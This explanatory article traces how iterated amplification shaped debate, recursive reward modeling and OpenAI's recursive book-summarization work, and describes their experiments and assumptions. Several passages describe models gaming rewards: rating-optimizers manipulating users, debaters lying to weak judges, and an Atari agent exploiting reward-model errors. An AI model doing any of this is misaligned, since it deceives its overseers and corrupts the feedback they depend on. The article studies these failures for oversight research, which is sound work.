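# How iterated amplification influenced AI safety via debate, recursive reward modeling and scalable oversight

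## Iterated amplification and the problem it was meant to solve

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to do or to judge. A person works on the task with help from several copies of an AI model, and together they produce better answers than the model could alone. The model then learns to give those answers by itself. Repeating this process is supposed to carry the model well past what the person could have taught it directly. Paul Christiano developed the idea in online posts from 2014 on, and in 2018, at OpenAI, he published an experiment on it with two colleagues. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed related schemes the same year, and versions of the idea recur in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily evaluate.

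Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the model is doing. In Go, a program can provide one by counting the score. No such program exists for labeling photographs, but a person can demonstrate the task or judge the model's output. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", where a person can do neither. One of its examples is designing a transit system. Nobody can demonstrate the best design or understand a proposal of that size well enough to grade it. A city could build the system and measure the results, but each data point would take ten years.

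In practice, developers reward something measurable that usually tracks the real goal. Christiano and colleagues point out that if user satisfaction is the measure of long-term benefit to society, a model that optimizes the ratings hard enough may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The missing signal is therefore a safety problem as well as a limit on what models can learn. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human judgments, already existed, and Christiano had helped develop it. His later retrospective, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, describes iterated amplification as one of the techniques that interested him for overcoming RLHF's fundamental difficulties.

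The term "scalable oversight" was in use before 2018. Amodei, Olah and colleagues, including Christiano, gave it a section in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), but they used it in a slightly different sense. Their example is an office-cleaning robot whose true objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. The user can make that judgment but doesn't have time to do so for every training example. The designer therefore relies on signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, which don't always match what the user wants. The main remedy the paper discusses is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and has to learn which of these signs predict it.

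The problem in 2016 was that good judgments were expensive, whereas the 2018 paper deals with cases where they are unavailable. Later writers use "scalable oversight" for both problems. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) credits the term to Amodei and colleagues and lists the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluation separately. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also separates them, using "amplified oversight" to work out whether an action is acceptable and cheaper AI judges because doing that for every action would cost too much. Iterated amplification addresses the difficulty of evaluation but increases its cost, since a person with a team of assistants takes longer to answer than a person giving a quick verdict.

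### How the method works

Iterated amplification requires that a person can break a task into smaller pieces and can do very small pieces directly. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language announcement of the research, illustrates both conditions with computer security. A person who cannot secure a whole network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The person can also decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

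In the amplification step, a person H answers a question Q with help from copies of a model X. H asks a copy of X a subquestion whose answer would help, then asks another, up to a fixed number, and uses the replies to write a final answer. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the combined system of H and the copies of X. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) gives a small example. A question-answering system cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. But it can answer that solubility is measured by how much dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, that a liter of water dissolves 360 grams of salt, and that a liter dissolves 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who thinks to ask for those three facts can work out that sugar is more soluble by a factor of about six.

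The other half of a round is distillation, training a single fast model to reproduce what the slower team does. X learns to give the team's answer at once, with no subquestions, and the next team then has better copies of X to call on. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* explains that quality rises with amplification and drops somewhat with distillation, because the imitation is imperfect, so the scheme only makes progress if the rise is larger than the drop. The rise need not be much larger. According to Christiano and colleagues, ten copies that together do 10 percent better than one are enough to give a useful signal.

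Having a person sit through every training question would be hopeless, so the 2018 version adds a second model, H′, that learns to imitate the person. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the system records every decision H makes.
2. H′ learns to predict those decisions, meaning which subquestion to ask next and what final answer to draw from the subanswers.
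3. H′ takes H's place and, working with X, turns out question-and-answer pairs in bulk.
4. X trains on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

H′ should need far fewer examples than X because its task is easier: it only has to split questions and combine answers. But it needs new examples throughout training, because X's answers change as X improves and H′ has to learn how H would respond to the new answers.

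One of the experiment's tasks shows how X improves. The task is to work out where a given item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated between 2 and 63 times. H can look up the effect of a single shuffle, and can split 2n shuffles into n shuffles and then n more, with one extra look-up if the number is odd. X starts out answering at random, but learns to copy the answers for two or three shuffles, which H can find with look-ups alone. The team can then answer questions about four to seven shuffles, because each one breaks into two that X can already answer. Once X has learned these, the team can answer a question about thirteen shuffles by asking X where the item goes after six, asking X where an item in *that* position goes after six more, and looking up the last one. The range then grows to 31 shuffles and then to 63, though nobody ever gives X a correct answer for 63.

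Errors also carry up from one level to the next. At each level, the team was slightly less accurate than X was at the level below, because the team needs several subanswers to all be right.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five tasks of this kind. Each task involves questions about a body of data, such as a graph or a list of definitions, that H never sees whole. H was a hard-coded program rather than a person, and it did the splitting. The last column of the table shows how many times it was called during training.

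| Task | Question for X | How the program splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after repeated shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Find the values of those variables, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all binary strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first open digit with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
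| Union find | What label belongs to the tree containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first step, ask the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |

The last two are messier than the table suggests. To find the first step of a shortest path, the program asks X for that step, gets a second candidate by asking again or by picking a neighboring point at random, and keeps whichever looks closer. The program is far from an efficient algorithm, but its answer only has to be slightly better than X's unaided guess.

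The researchers also trained a comparison model by supervised learning on the correct answers. Amplification came close to matching it on all five tasks without ever seeing a correct answer to a full question. It took modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question, because producing each training target meant calling both X and H′ between three and ten times. But it needed only what Christiano and colleagues call "tens of thousands" of decomposition examples from the expert (a slightly generous rounding, according to their table), while supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, at least a thousand times as many. They expected realistic tasks to need many more decomposition examples, since imitating how a person breaks up a problem might require a good language model. They also expected the gap to persist, because they thought splitting a task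 with X's help is easier than solving it without that help.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged limits on how far the experiments support the larger proposal. Because a program stood in for the person, they wrote, the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". All five tasks have right answers that a computer can check, while the method is intended for tasks without such answers. X learned by imitating the team, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications the team would instead define a reward for X to maximize. They also began with a set of questions that already covered the subquestions, which the designer of a real system would have to construct. One might add that the experiments don't test alignment, meaning whether a system tries to do what people want, because a task such as repeating a shuffle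 involves no values that could be lost during training.

The experiment did show that amplification can train stably without an external measure of success, at least in these five cases. The most similar method, expert iteration, has such a measure when it is used in AlphaGo Zero. There, a slow search through possible moves improves on a network's quick guess, the network learns to predict what the search found, and the rules of Go decide who won. In amplification, a good answer is defined only implicitly, by how H combines the subanswers. X also learns to imitate a team that includes X itself, so its target changes during training, which could easily have made training unstable.

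### The general definition and its history

Christiano's definition of iterated amplification is much broader than the 2018 algorithm. It covers any training scheme that combines an amplification procedure, which makes an agent more capable, with a distillation procedure, which uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent, and feeds the output of each into the other. Splitting up questions is the main candidate for amplification, but other procedures would qualify, and the scheme doesn't have to involve a human. Christiano describes it in his online collection of posts, *Iterated Amplification*, as "a general outline into which we can substitute arbitrary algorithms".

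He hopes the result is aligned if three conditions hold:

- Amplification preserves alignment, so that a team of well-behaved copies does not turn into a system with aims of its own.
- Distillation preserves alignment, provided the expert is smart enough relative to the agent it trains.
- Amplification produces experts that are smart enough.

The reasoning is inductive: if the first agent is aligned and every step preserves alignment, the last agent will be aligned too. By March 2017, Christiano had seen a gap in this argument. An agent may be aligned only with high probability, and the chance of failure could grow exponentially from round to round. He still gave the basic strategy perhaps as high as a 50 percent chance of eventually working for one broad class of reinforcement learning.

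The cost problem of 2016 returns here, because the amplified team is too expensive to consult often during training. Christiano gave an example he would be happy with, in which the team costs 1,000 times as much to run as the agent and is consulted once for every 10,000 runs of the agent. Oversight then adds 10 percent to the cost. Learning a reward and making the agent robust require extra training, which adds another 10 percent, for a total overhead of 20 percent. For distillation, he usually had in mind semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the remedy Amodei and colleagues had discussed for their cleaning robot.

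All of this was public before the October 2018 paper. In December 2014 Christiano described a human overseer, Hugh, who consults an AI called Arthur while rating Arthur's own actions, so that the overseer grows more capable as the AI does. *Capability amplification* followed on October 2, 2016. The January 2017 slides *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) outlined the whole loop, in which an expert trains a weak agent, the two work together and think longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. The March 2017 post with the cost estimate explained the loop at length. By the spring of 2018 other people were explaining and assessing the approach. A forum index of posts on *iterated amplification* links to an explanation by Ajeya Cotra dated March 5, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018) published an assessment written on March 16.

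In May 2018, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue before a human judge. The three could draw on years of posts and on the unpublished amplification paper, which two of them had co-written and which they cited as in review.

Access of that kind makes influence possible but does not prove it, and Christiano's definition is so broad that it is easy to see influence where there was none. AlphaGo Zero has both pieces, with search to amplify and a network to distill into, but Christiano treats it as a sign that people would arrive at such schemes without reading him. Irving and colleagues, by contrast, report that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, though Christiano does not regard it as a straightforward instance of his definition. Anyone can check whether a work fits the definition by looking for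 the two pieces and the loop between them, but the best evidence that it descends from amplification is usually its authors' own account of where the idea came from.

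## Debate as an adversarial form of amplification

Irving and colleagues say they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification," which is direct evidence that work on amplification led to debate. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving, the lead author, said he came to debate by thinking about amplification and talking a lot with Christiano. He described debate as a variant of amplification.

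He also credited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Irving had worried that splitting up questions would waste so much effort that amplification couldn't compete with unsafe ways of building AI. He had also considered training a model to explain another model's answers, in case people couldn't follow them. But people might not follow the explanations either, so the explainer would need its own explainer, and so on, which struck him as "ridiculous epicycles". Then AlphaGo played a two-player game very well, partly by searching through a tree of moves during training. Irving saw that if the explainer looks for flaws in the answer, and the next explainer looks for flaws in those flaws, the process becomes a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and machine learning was already good at such games.

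Irving reached debate through amplification, but Christiano had been interested in both for years. Part of the idea appears in his early Arbital post *Human arguments and AI control*, where he considered calling an action good to the extent that he would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation, written by AI systems, of its pros, cons and alternatives. In a forum discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, he also recalled what his main argument for debates had been in 2015, a year before he posted *Capability amplification*.

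### The game and its central claim

Two AI systems see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Each system tries to win, but neither is assigned to lie, and they may give the same answer. Because human time is limited, a model that predicts the judge's verdicts can replace the person in most debates. After training, the user can take the opening answer without running the debate.

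Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training systems to win should make them honest. They present this as an empirical claim, which could be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge would have picked Bali after Bob's first statement and Alaska after Alice's reply, without knowing enough either time. The debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

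Alice and Bob follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should have won, because she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice. People planning a trip together wouldn't normally talk this way, but the rule keeps debates short. If both sides always choose their best argument, the line they follow is also evidence about the lines they skipped.

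### Long games and deep recursion

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, can help show which problems a weak judge can decide with the help of a debate. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

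| Statements before the verdict | What H has to settle | Class of problems | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

With no statements, the judge H answers alone. With one, a model supplies an answer that H only has to check. With two, the answer is yes if Alice can find a statement x that convinces H whatever reply y Bob gives. Each extra statement lets H settle questions at least as hard as before, and probably harder. If the number of statements can grow with the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in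 Go with a limited number of turns is one such problem.

Computer scientists can also define PSPACE without games, as the set of problems a procedure can solve by calling itself on smaller pieces to polynomial depth. Amplification is recursive in the same way, since each subquestion can lead to further subquestions. The two definitions agree because a computer exploring an enormous tree of moves or subquestions one branch at a time only has to remember its current branch. In theory, debate and amplification should therefore be able to solve the same problems.

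The theorem assumes that the judge never errs and that the debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Still, the analogy suggests that a weak judge need not limit which questions the training signal can cover.

### Counting primes both ways

One of the paper's examples is counting the primes up to a very large number. The numbers from 1 to 16 are enough to show how it works. Six of them are prime: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

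To count the primes from 1 to 16 in amplification, the person asks one copy of the model how many there are from 1 to 8 and another how many there are from 9 to 16, gets 4 and 2, and answers 6. The model learned those two counts from teams that split the smaller ranges in the same way. The splitting continues down to single numbers, where the person only has to say whether the number is prime. The full tree has 31 questions, 16 of them about single numbers.

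In debate, suppose Alice says 7. She must then say how many primes are in each half. The true counts add up to 6, so at least one of her figures has to be false. Say she claims 4 and 3. Bob challenges the 3, Alice has to split that range too, and the lie follows her down:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
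| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks that Alice's figures add up at each split, and at the end that 15 is 3 times 5. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she could not have removed it. If she had said 6 and given the true counts, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. For the first million or so numbers, the tree contains about two million questions, but a debate needs only twenty splits.

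But Bob has to know which half is false. If he can't tell, Alice's answer of 7 stands. This weakness underlies the later problem of obfuscated arguments, in which nobody in the debate can find the faulty step.

### What the adversary changes

Irving and colleagues map amplification onto debate by dividing amplification into three modules. The answerer is the model X, the questioner proposes subquestions, and the checker combines the subanswers. (In the 2018 amplification experiment, H′, the model that imitated the expert, was both questioner and checker.) The answerer corresponds to the debater defending an answer, and the checker to the judge. The questioner corresponds more loosely to the opposing debater, because a questioner learns by copying the subquestions people ask, while a debater learns by winning.

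Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he thought that difference mattered because, in ordinary amplification, the person's list of subquestions has to be complete. He imagined a group of people assessing a job applicant. None of them wants to be racist, but none thinks to ask whether the applicant's name is influencing them, so the bias affects one subanswer after another. In debate, an opponent trying to win could bring it up. A debater picks the subquestion most likely to expose a false answer instead of listing several, so a single debate follows one path through amplification's tree.

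Christiano was less sure that amplification depends so heavily on good questions. In the forum discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Wei Dai asked whether a person using amplification to test a cryptosystem would have to be an expert codebreaker. Christiano saw no reason why, since the person could ask the model for two solutions, add a random one, and keep the best of the three. This amounts to reinforcement learning inside amplification, and Christiano said it is dangerous in the same way, because it can introduce optimization for something other than what people want. Amplification can therefore work without expert questions, but it loses some of the safety that one might have hoped to get from imitating people.

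The feedback also differs, because amplification trains the model at every step and each subanswer has to stand on its own, while in debate the verdict covers the whole game and everything Alice says supports her original answer. Christiano thought debate's main advantage was that a debater trying to win can steer toward the subquestion where an error lies, which amplification may never happen to train on. In the example of counting to a million, a random path down the tree ends at any given number about once in a million tries, while Bob can get there in twenty moves.

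Judging the debate as a whole also gives Alice a reason to defend an early mistake. Irving and colleagues consider treating each turn as a separate agent with its own reward, so that Alice's reward for a later turn doesn't depend on what she said earlier. The judge would then have to rate individual statements, which may be much harder than picking a winner. For example, an amateur can see who won a game of Go without being able to tell which moves were mistakes.

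The vacation example also shows that debate can take fewer steps than amplification. If the judge can compare any two destinations, a debate about the best one needs only two statements, because Bob can beat any inferior choice by naming a better one. Amplification has to narrow the field in stages because a person can ask only a few subquestions at a time, so choosing among a thousand destinations by pairwise comparison takes about ten levels. Irving and colleagues expect debate to do better whenever there are many possible subquestions, but add that the advantage disappears if the designer trains amplification's questioner as an adversary.

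Short debates also depend more on the debaters' ability. In the podcast, Irving gave the example of a world with exactly one black swan. A debater can claim that there are no black swans and challenge the opponent to produce one. An opponent who isn't strong enough to find it will lose to a false claim.

### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues ran the 2018 paper's one formal experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, because language models were then too weak for real debates. Both debaters see the image, but the judge does not. One debater must argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each names its digit, and then they take turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. The pixels must be real and come from the digit itself, not the blank background. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognize digits from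 a few random pixels, picks whichever of the two named digits looks more likely.

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change the lie | Debate, liar names a digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate raised accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four, as the last column shows. Accuracy is lower in the middle column because the judge there chooses among all ten digits, as it does when working alone, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. The difference between the first two columns is the fairest estimate of what the choice of pixels adds by itself, which is 15 points with six pixels and about 11 with four. The rest of the gain came from making the liar commit to one wrong digit, which accounted for more than half of the gain with four pixels.

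Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was especially easy. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because debaters were not allowed to point to background pixels, so an honest debater could not show an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, and they simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. Neither was a trained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would settle on honest play. Irving and colleagues worried that it might not, because two honest debaters could forget how to expose lies, and lying would then start to win again. The game tests whether honesty has an advantage when two sides choose what a weak judge sees. It has no subquestions, so it doesn't test the narrowing of a dispute that the prime-counting debate depends on.

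Most importantly, the experiment did not test human judges. Unlike a network that classifies pixels, people have prior beliefs and tend to accept arguments that support them. They may also lose track of a long debate even if they could check each step separately. In a dispute over a proof in unfamiliar mathematics, the debaters might narrow the disagreement to one inference, but the judge would have to check it without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues thought debates could be reliable if the judge's skill was above some threshold, but they did not know whether people reach it. They wrote that if people fall short, debates that end in an honest admission of ignorance would be fine, but successful lies could be disastrous.

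Irving and colleagues informally tested debates in which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. They report in OpenAI's announcement that the honest player tended to win, so much so that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar a fair chance. That task was easy, though, and in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found that honesty was a much less dependable strategy when people debated physics problems in 2019.

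### Whether both work or neither does

Christiano doesn't count debate as a straightforward instance of iterated amplification, but he wrote that he and Irving both considered the two nearly equivalent, in the sense that probably either both will work or neither will. He wrote this in a comment on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a post announcing a DeepMind research plan.

Debate doesn't fit his definition because no stronger team produces answers for a model to copy. Two debaters play each other, and the judge does not have to improve between rounds. As a result, Irving said in his interview with the Future of Life Institute, debates would have to keep getting longer as questions got harder, whereas one could imagine running amplification forever. He expected eventually to need another scheme or to build debate into a larger one.

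The prediction that debate and amplification will either both work or both fail is most convincing where they share an assumption. Both require that people can judge small pieces correctly and that an error in a large answer shows up in some small piece. Some knowledge may not break into pieces. Irving gave the example of a forecaster who has looked at a lot of past weather and simply feels that it will rain tomorrow. He raised this as a problem for debate, but in amplification a person would have just as much trouble splitting the forecast into subquestions.

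Debate and amplification rest on partly different assumptions, so one could work without the other. If people can recognize a decisive objection but would never have thought of it, debate may succeed where ordinary amplification fails. If people are easy to fool, debate looks worse, because it trains models to win people over. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, made a similar point to the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021, saying that if convincing but wrong arguments are a problem, debate will have that problem and amplification might.

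In the forum discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Irving wrote that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely much on amplification being less adversarial. Christiano expected to combine imitation with reinforcement learning in the long run. The model would then offer two answers and a person would choose the better one with the help of subquestions, a setup he called "very similar to debate". Evan Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) proposed a training method that can be set anywhere between amplification and debate. Teams, each made up of a person and a model, debate each other, and the model learns both from the verdict and by imitating its team.

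Rohin Shah objected that the case for honest play might not hold when the players act through a person. He compared it to advising someone at rock-paper-scissors who, when told to play paper, plays rock a third of the time. The best adviser would recommend paper half the time, though nobody playing for themselves would choose it that often. Hubinger replied that he mainly wanted the method to end up as amplification, so he was not very worried about an imperfect match with debate.

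Christiano's prediction is therefore more plausible for the versions he expected people to build, in which both debate and amplification use reinforcement learning, than for the version of amplification he tested in 2018, which was trained only by imitation. If experiments on debate showed that people can't judge even small, isolated claims, that would count against both schemes, but evidence that a skilled liar can persuade a judge to reject the truth would count mainly against debate.

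## Recursive reward modeling and the book summary experiment

In November 2018, a month after the amplification experiment, researchers at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling (RRM), another way to help a person judge work too hard to judge alone. The help comes from AI agents that people have already trained on easier tasks. An agent here is a system that takes a series of actions, for example to play a game or use a computer.

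*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) starts from ordinary reward modeling. A user watches an agent and gives feedback. A reward model learns to predict that feedback, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to get high scores from the reward model. The user only has to recognize good results. Leike said in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that he could tell from a video whether an agent had done a backflip, even though he couldn't do one himself.

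The method therefore assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admit that this assumption can fail for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. They argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one.

Some outcomes are still too hard for an unaided person to evaluate. Few people can read machine code, and the effects of putting a new gene into an ecosystem may take years to appear. For such tasks, the user trains a first agent, A₁, with ordinary feedback. A₁ then helps the user evaluate a second agent, A₂, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate Aₖ.

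Leike and colleagues give the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Without help, the user would have to read the whole novel before giving any feedback. A helper agent therefore summarizes the plot and character development, checks the spelling and grammar, and assesses how the prose flows, and the user rates the novel using these reports. These tasks are easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can train the helper with reward modeling too.

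The list of things to check has to be complete, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates. In the 2019 interview, Leike expected human experts to write these lists by hand and thought three to five levels of helpers might be enough for many tasks. Beyond that, the experts wouldn't know how to break up the evaluation, so agents would have to propose the lists for people to judge.

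### Judging outcomes instead of showing the reasoning

Leike and colleagues call the approach used in the 2018 amplification experiment "imitating expert reasoning" and illustrate it with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them. The model learns to ask such questions and to estimate the answer from the replies.

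With RRM, the user doesn't have to show how to make the estimate. The agent can use any method, and the user judges the result, perhaps with a helper that looks up the population. People split up the evaluation, but the agent doesn't have to split up its own work.

Each approach has a drawback. Leike and colleagues thought that imitating an expert's reasoning would make a model easier to understand and trust, but that it might not be economically competitive if the expert reasoned poorly or if judging results was much easier than producing them. They wanted agents that could find brilliant solutions no person would have demonstrated, such as a famous move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. But an agent that is free to find such solutions can also find ways to hack its reward.

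RRM nevertheless has both parts of Christiano's general definition. The helpers amplify the user by making them a more capable evaluator. Leike explained in the interview that a single model then learns to predict the verdict of the whole tree of helpers and people, and this model supplies the reward for training the main agent. Unlike the model in the amplification experiment, which learned the team's answers, the reward model learns the team's judgments.

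### Where the idea came from

Leike and colleagues wrote that RRM "can be thought of as an instance of *iterated amplification*", with reward modeling in place of supervised or imitation learning. This places RRM within Christiano's framework, but it doesn't show how the team came up with the idea. The comments on Vika's forum announcement are better evidence of that.

Wei Dai asked there whether the proposal was a subset of Christiano's agenda, since an earlier post by Christiano had described something very similar, including reward modeling and the recursion. Leike answered that he was "not entirely sure". He wrote that while developing RRM, his team had understood amplification to be "quite different". They had taken it to mean the approach they ended up calling imitating expert reasoning, after consulting Christiano and the researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller. He now took amplification to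 be so broad that it covered debate and AlphaGo as well, and it wasn't obvious to him what it left out.

Christiano replied that RRM fits his framework, but that as far as he knew DeepMind's team had "arrived at" RRM "mostly independently". He had meant the framework mainly as a tool for analysis, and hoped he hadn't made it harder for others to get credit for ideas that fit it. Wei Dai still wondered whether the team had not read the earlier post, and nobody in the thread answered.

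Christiano's reply is strong evidence because he had the most to gain from claiming RRM as his own. He deserves credit for publishing the basic idea first, since his 2014 post about Hugh and Arthur already had a person rating an AI's actions with that AI's help. Leike's team deserves credit for reaching RRM largely by themselves and for developing it into a research plan for agents. "Mostly" allows for some influence, and Leike said that Christiano's comments had been very helpful in writing the paper. In 2017 the two had also co-written a paper on training agents from human preferences, which Leike's team cited as one of the prototypes of reward modeling. RRM is therefore better described as related to amplification than as derived from it.

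### Errors that build up

Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes in the next. They hoped to dampen errors by using several agents together or by training agents to look for mistakes. They argued that if the errors stay within bounds, one could show by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned, much as Christiano had argued for amplification.

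Mistakes in a reward model can do more damage than random noise because the agent may learn to seek them out. Leike described an agent playing the Atari game *Hero*, in which players score by shooting spiders with a laser. The agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting, and then turn away. The reward model rewarded each shot as if it had hit, so the agent could repeat the trick forever without killing the spider. A person who keeps watching can correct this with more feedback. In a tall hierarchy, however, the person relies on helpers to see what the agent is doing, so the person could easily miss a mistake that the helpers miss.

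The user can also be the source of the error. Wei Dai pointed out in the forum thread that human judgment may be reliable only in familiar situations, and that a powerful AI could make the user's surroundings unfamiliar. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was outside the scope of the proposal, which dealt with aligning one agent to one user.

By December 2019, Leike's team had done little work on how errors accumulate, and he said the recursive part of the method was "only in the idea stage". One difficulty was finding a task that was too hard for a person to evaluate directly, since otherwise helpers would be unnecessary, but easy enough for the AI systems of the time. He considered chess, with an amateur judging whether a position was checkmate and a helper coloring the squares under threat. But AI could already play chess, and he thought simpler experiments could show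 how well training works despite wrong labels.

### Summarizing books in pieces

Summarizing novels was the kind of task Leike had been looking for. OpenAI's labelers, the people it paid to write and judge summaries, took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, yet language models could already summarize short texts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books in stages. According to Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike had joined OpenAI early that year and managed the team with Christiano.

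Wu and colleagues call their approach to summarizing books "directly inspired by" the 2018 papers on amplification and recursive reward modeling. They took the idea of splitting up the task from those papers, but their training procedure most closely followed earlier OpenAI work on summarizing short posts. In *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI presented the project as a test of alignment techniques that could scale to harder tasks.

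GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. A program therefore cut each book into chunks of about 600 tokens. The model summarized every chunk, the program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text, and the model summarized that. The process repeated until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 chunks and usually needed three rounds of combining. The program also showed the model earlier summaries from the same level for some context.

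Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the figures for *Romeo and Juliet*:

| Stage | Pieces of text | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| The play | 1 | 25,433 |
| Summaries of sections | 72 | 5,809 |
| Summaries of those summaries | 7 | 692 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 |

Labelers worked on one piece at a time. They first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they chose the better of two summaries by the model. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the summarizing model was trained to score well on the reward model. The same summarizing model handled every level, because each task was to turn a text into a shorter one.

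The time labelers spent on each task gives some support to the assumption that evaluating is easier than producing. For a chunk of a book, reading took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary another 4, and comparing two summaries 1.5. Since labelers usually made three comparisons after reading a chunk once, comparisons were about three times as fast to collect as written summaries. For a whole book the difference nearly disappears, because judging a summary against the book still requires 12 hours of reading, while writing a summary adds only a little over an hour. Most of the time saved came from labelers not having to read the whole book, since reading and summarizing one took more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

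### What the experiment left out

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a specific form of iterated amplification, with some differences. A fixed program did all the splitting, so no model learned which questions to ask. They also left out the final distillation, in which a single model would learn to summarize a whole book directly. That would have required a model able to read a very long text, and it wouldn't have saved much computation on new books, since most of the computation was spent on the chunks.

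| | Amplification experiment (2018) | RRM as proposed | Book summaries (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | A program, which a model learns to imitate | The user, who splits the evaluation | A fixed program |
| What the helpers provide | Answers to subquestions | Help with judging the outcome | Summaries of smaller parts |
| What the model learns from | The team's answers | The user's judgments, through a reward model | Written summaries, then comparisons |
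| Who does the finished task | One model, in one step | One agent | One model, called many times |

The experiment fits RRM less closely. Wu and colleagues write that their method counts as a form of RRM if the lower-level summaries are meant to help a person evaluate the higher-level ones. But they told labelers to judge each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the bottom level, that text consisted of lower-level summaries. If one of them contained a mistake, a higher summary could repeat it and still get a good rating.

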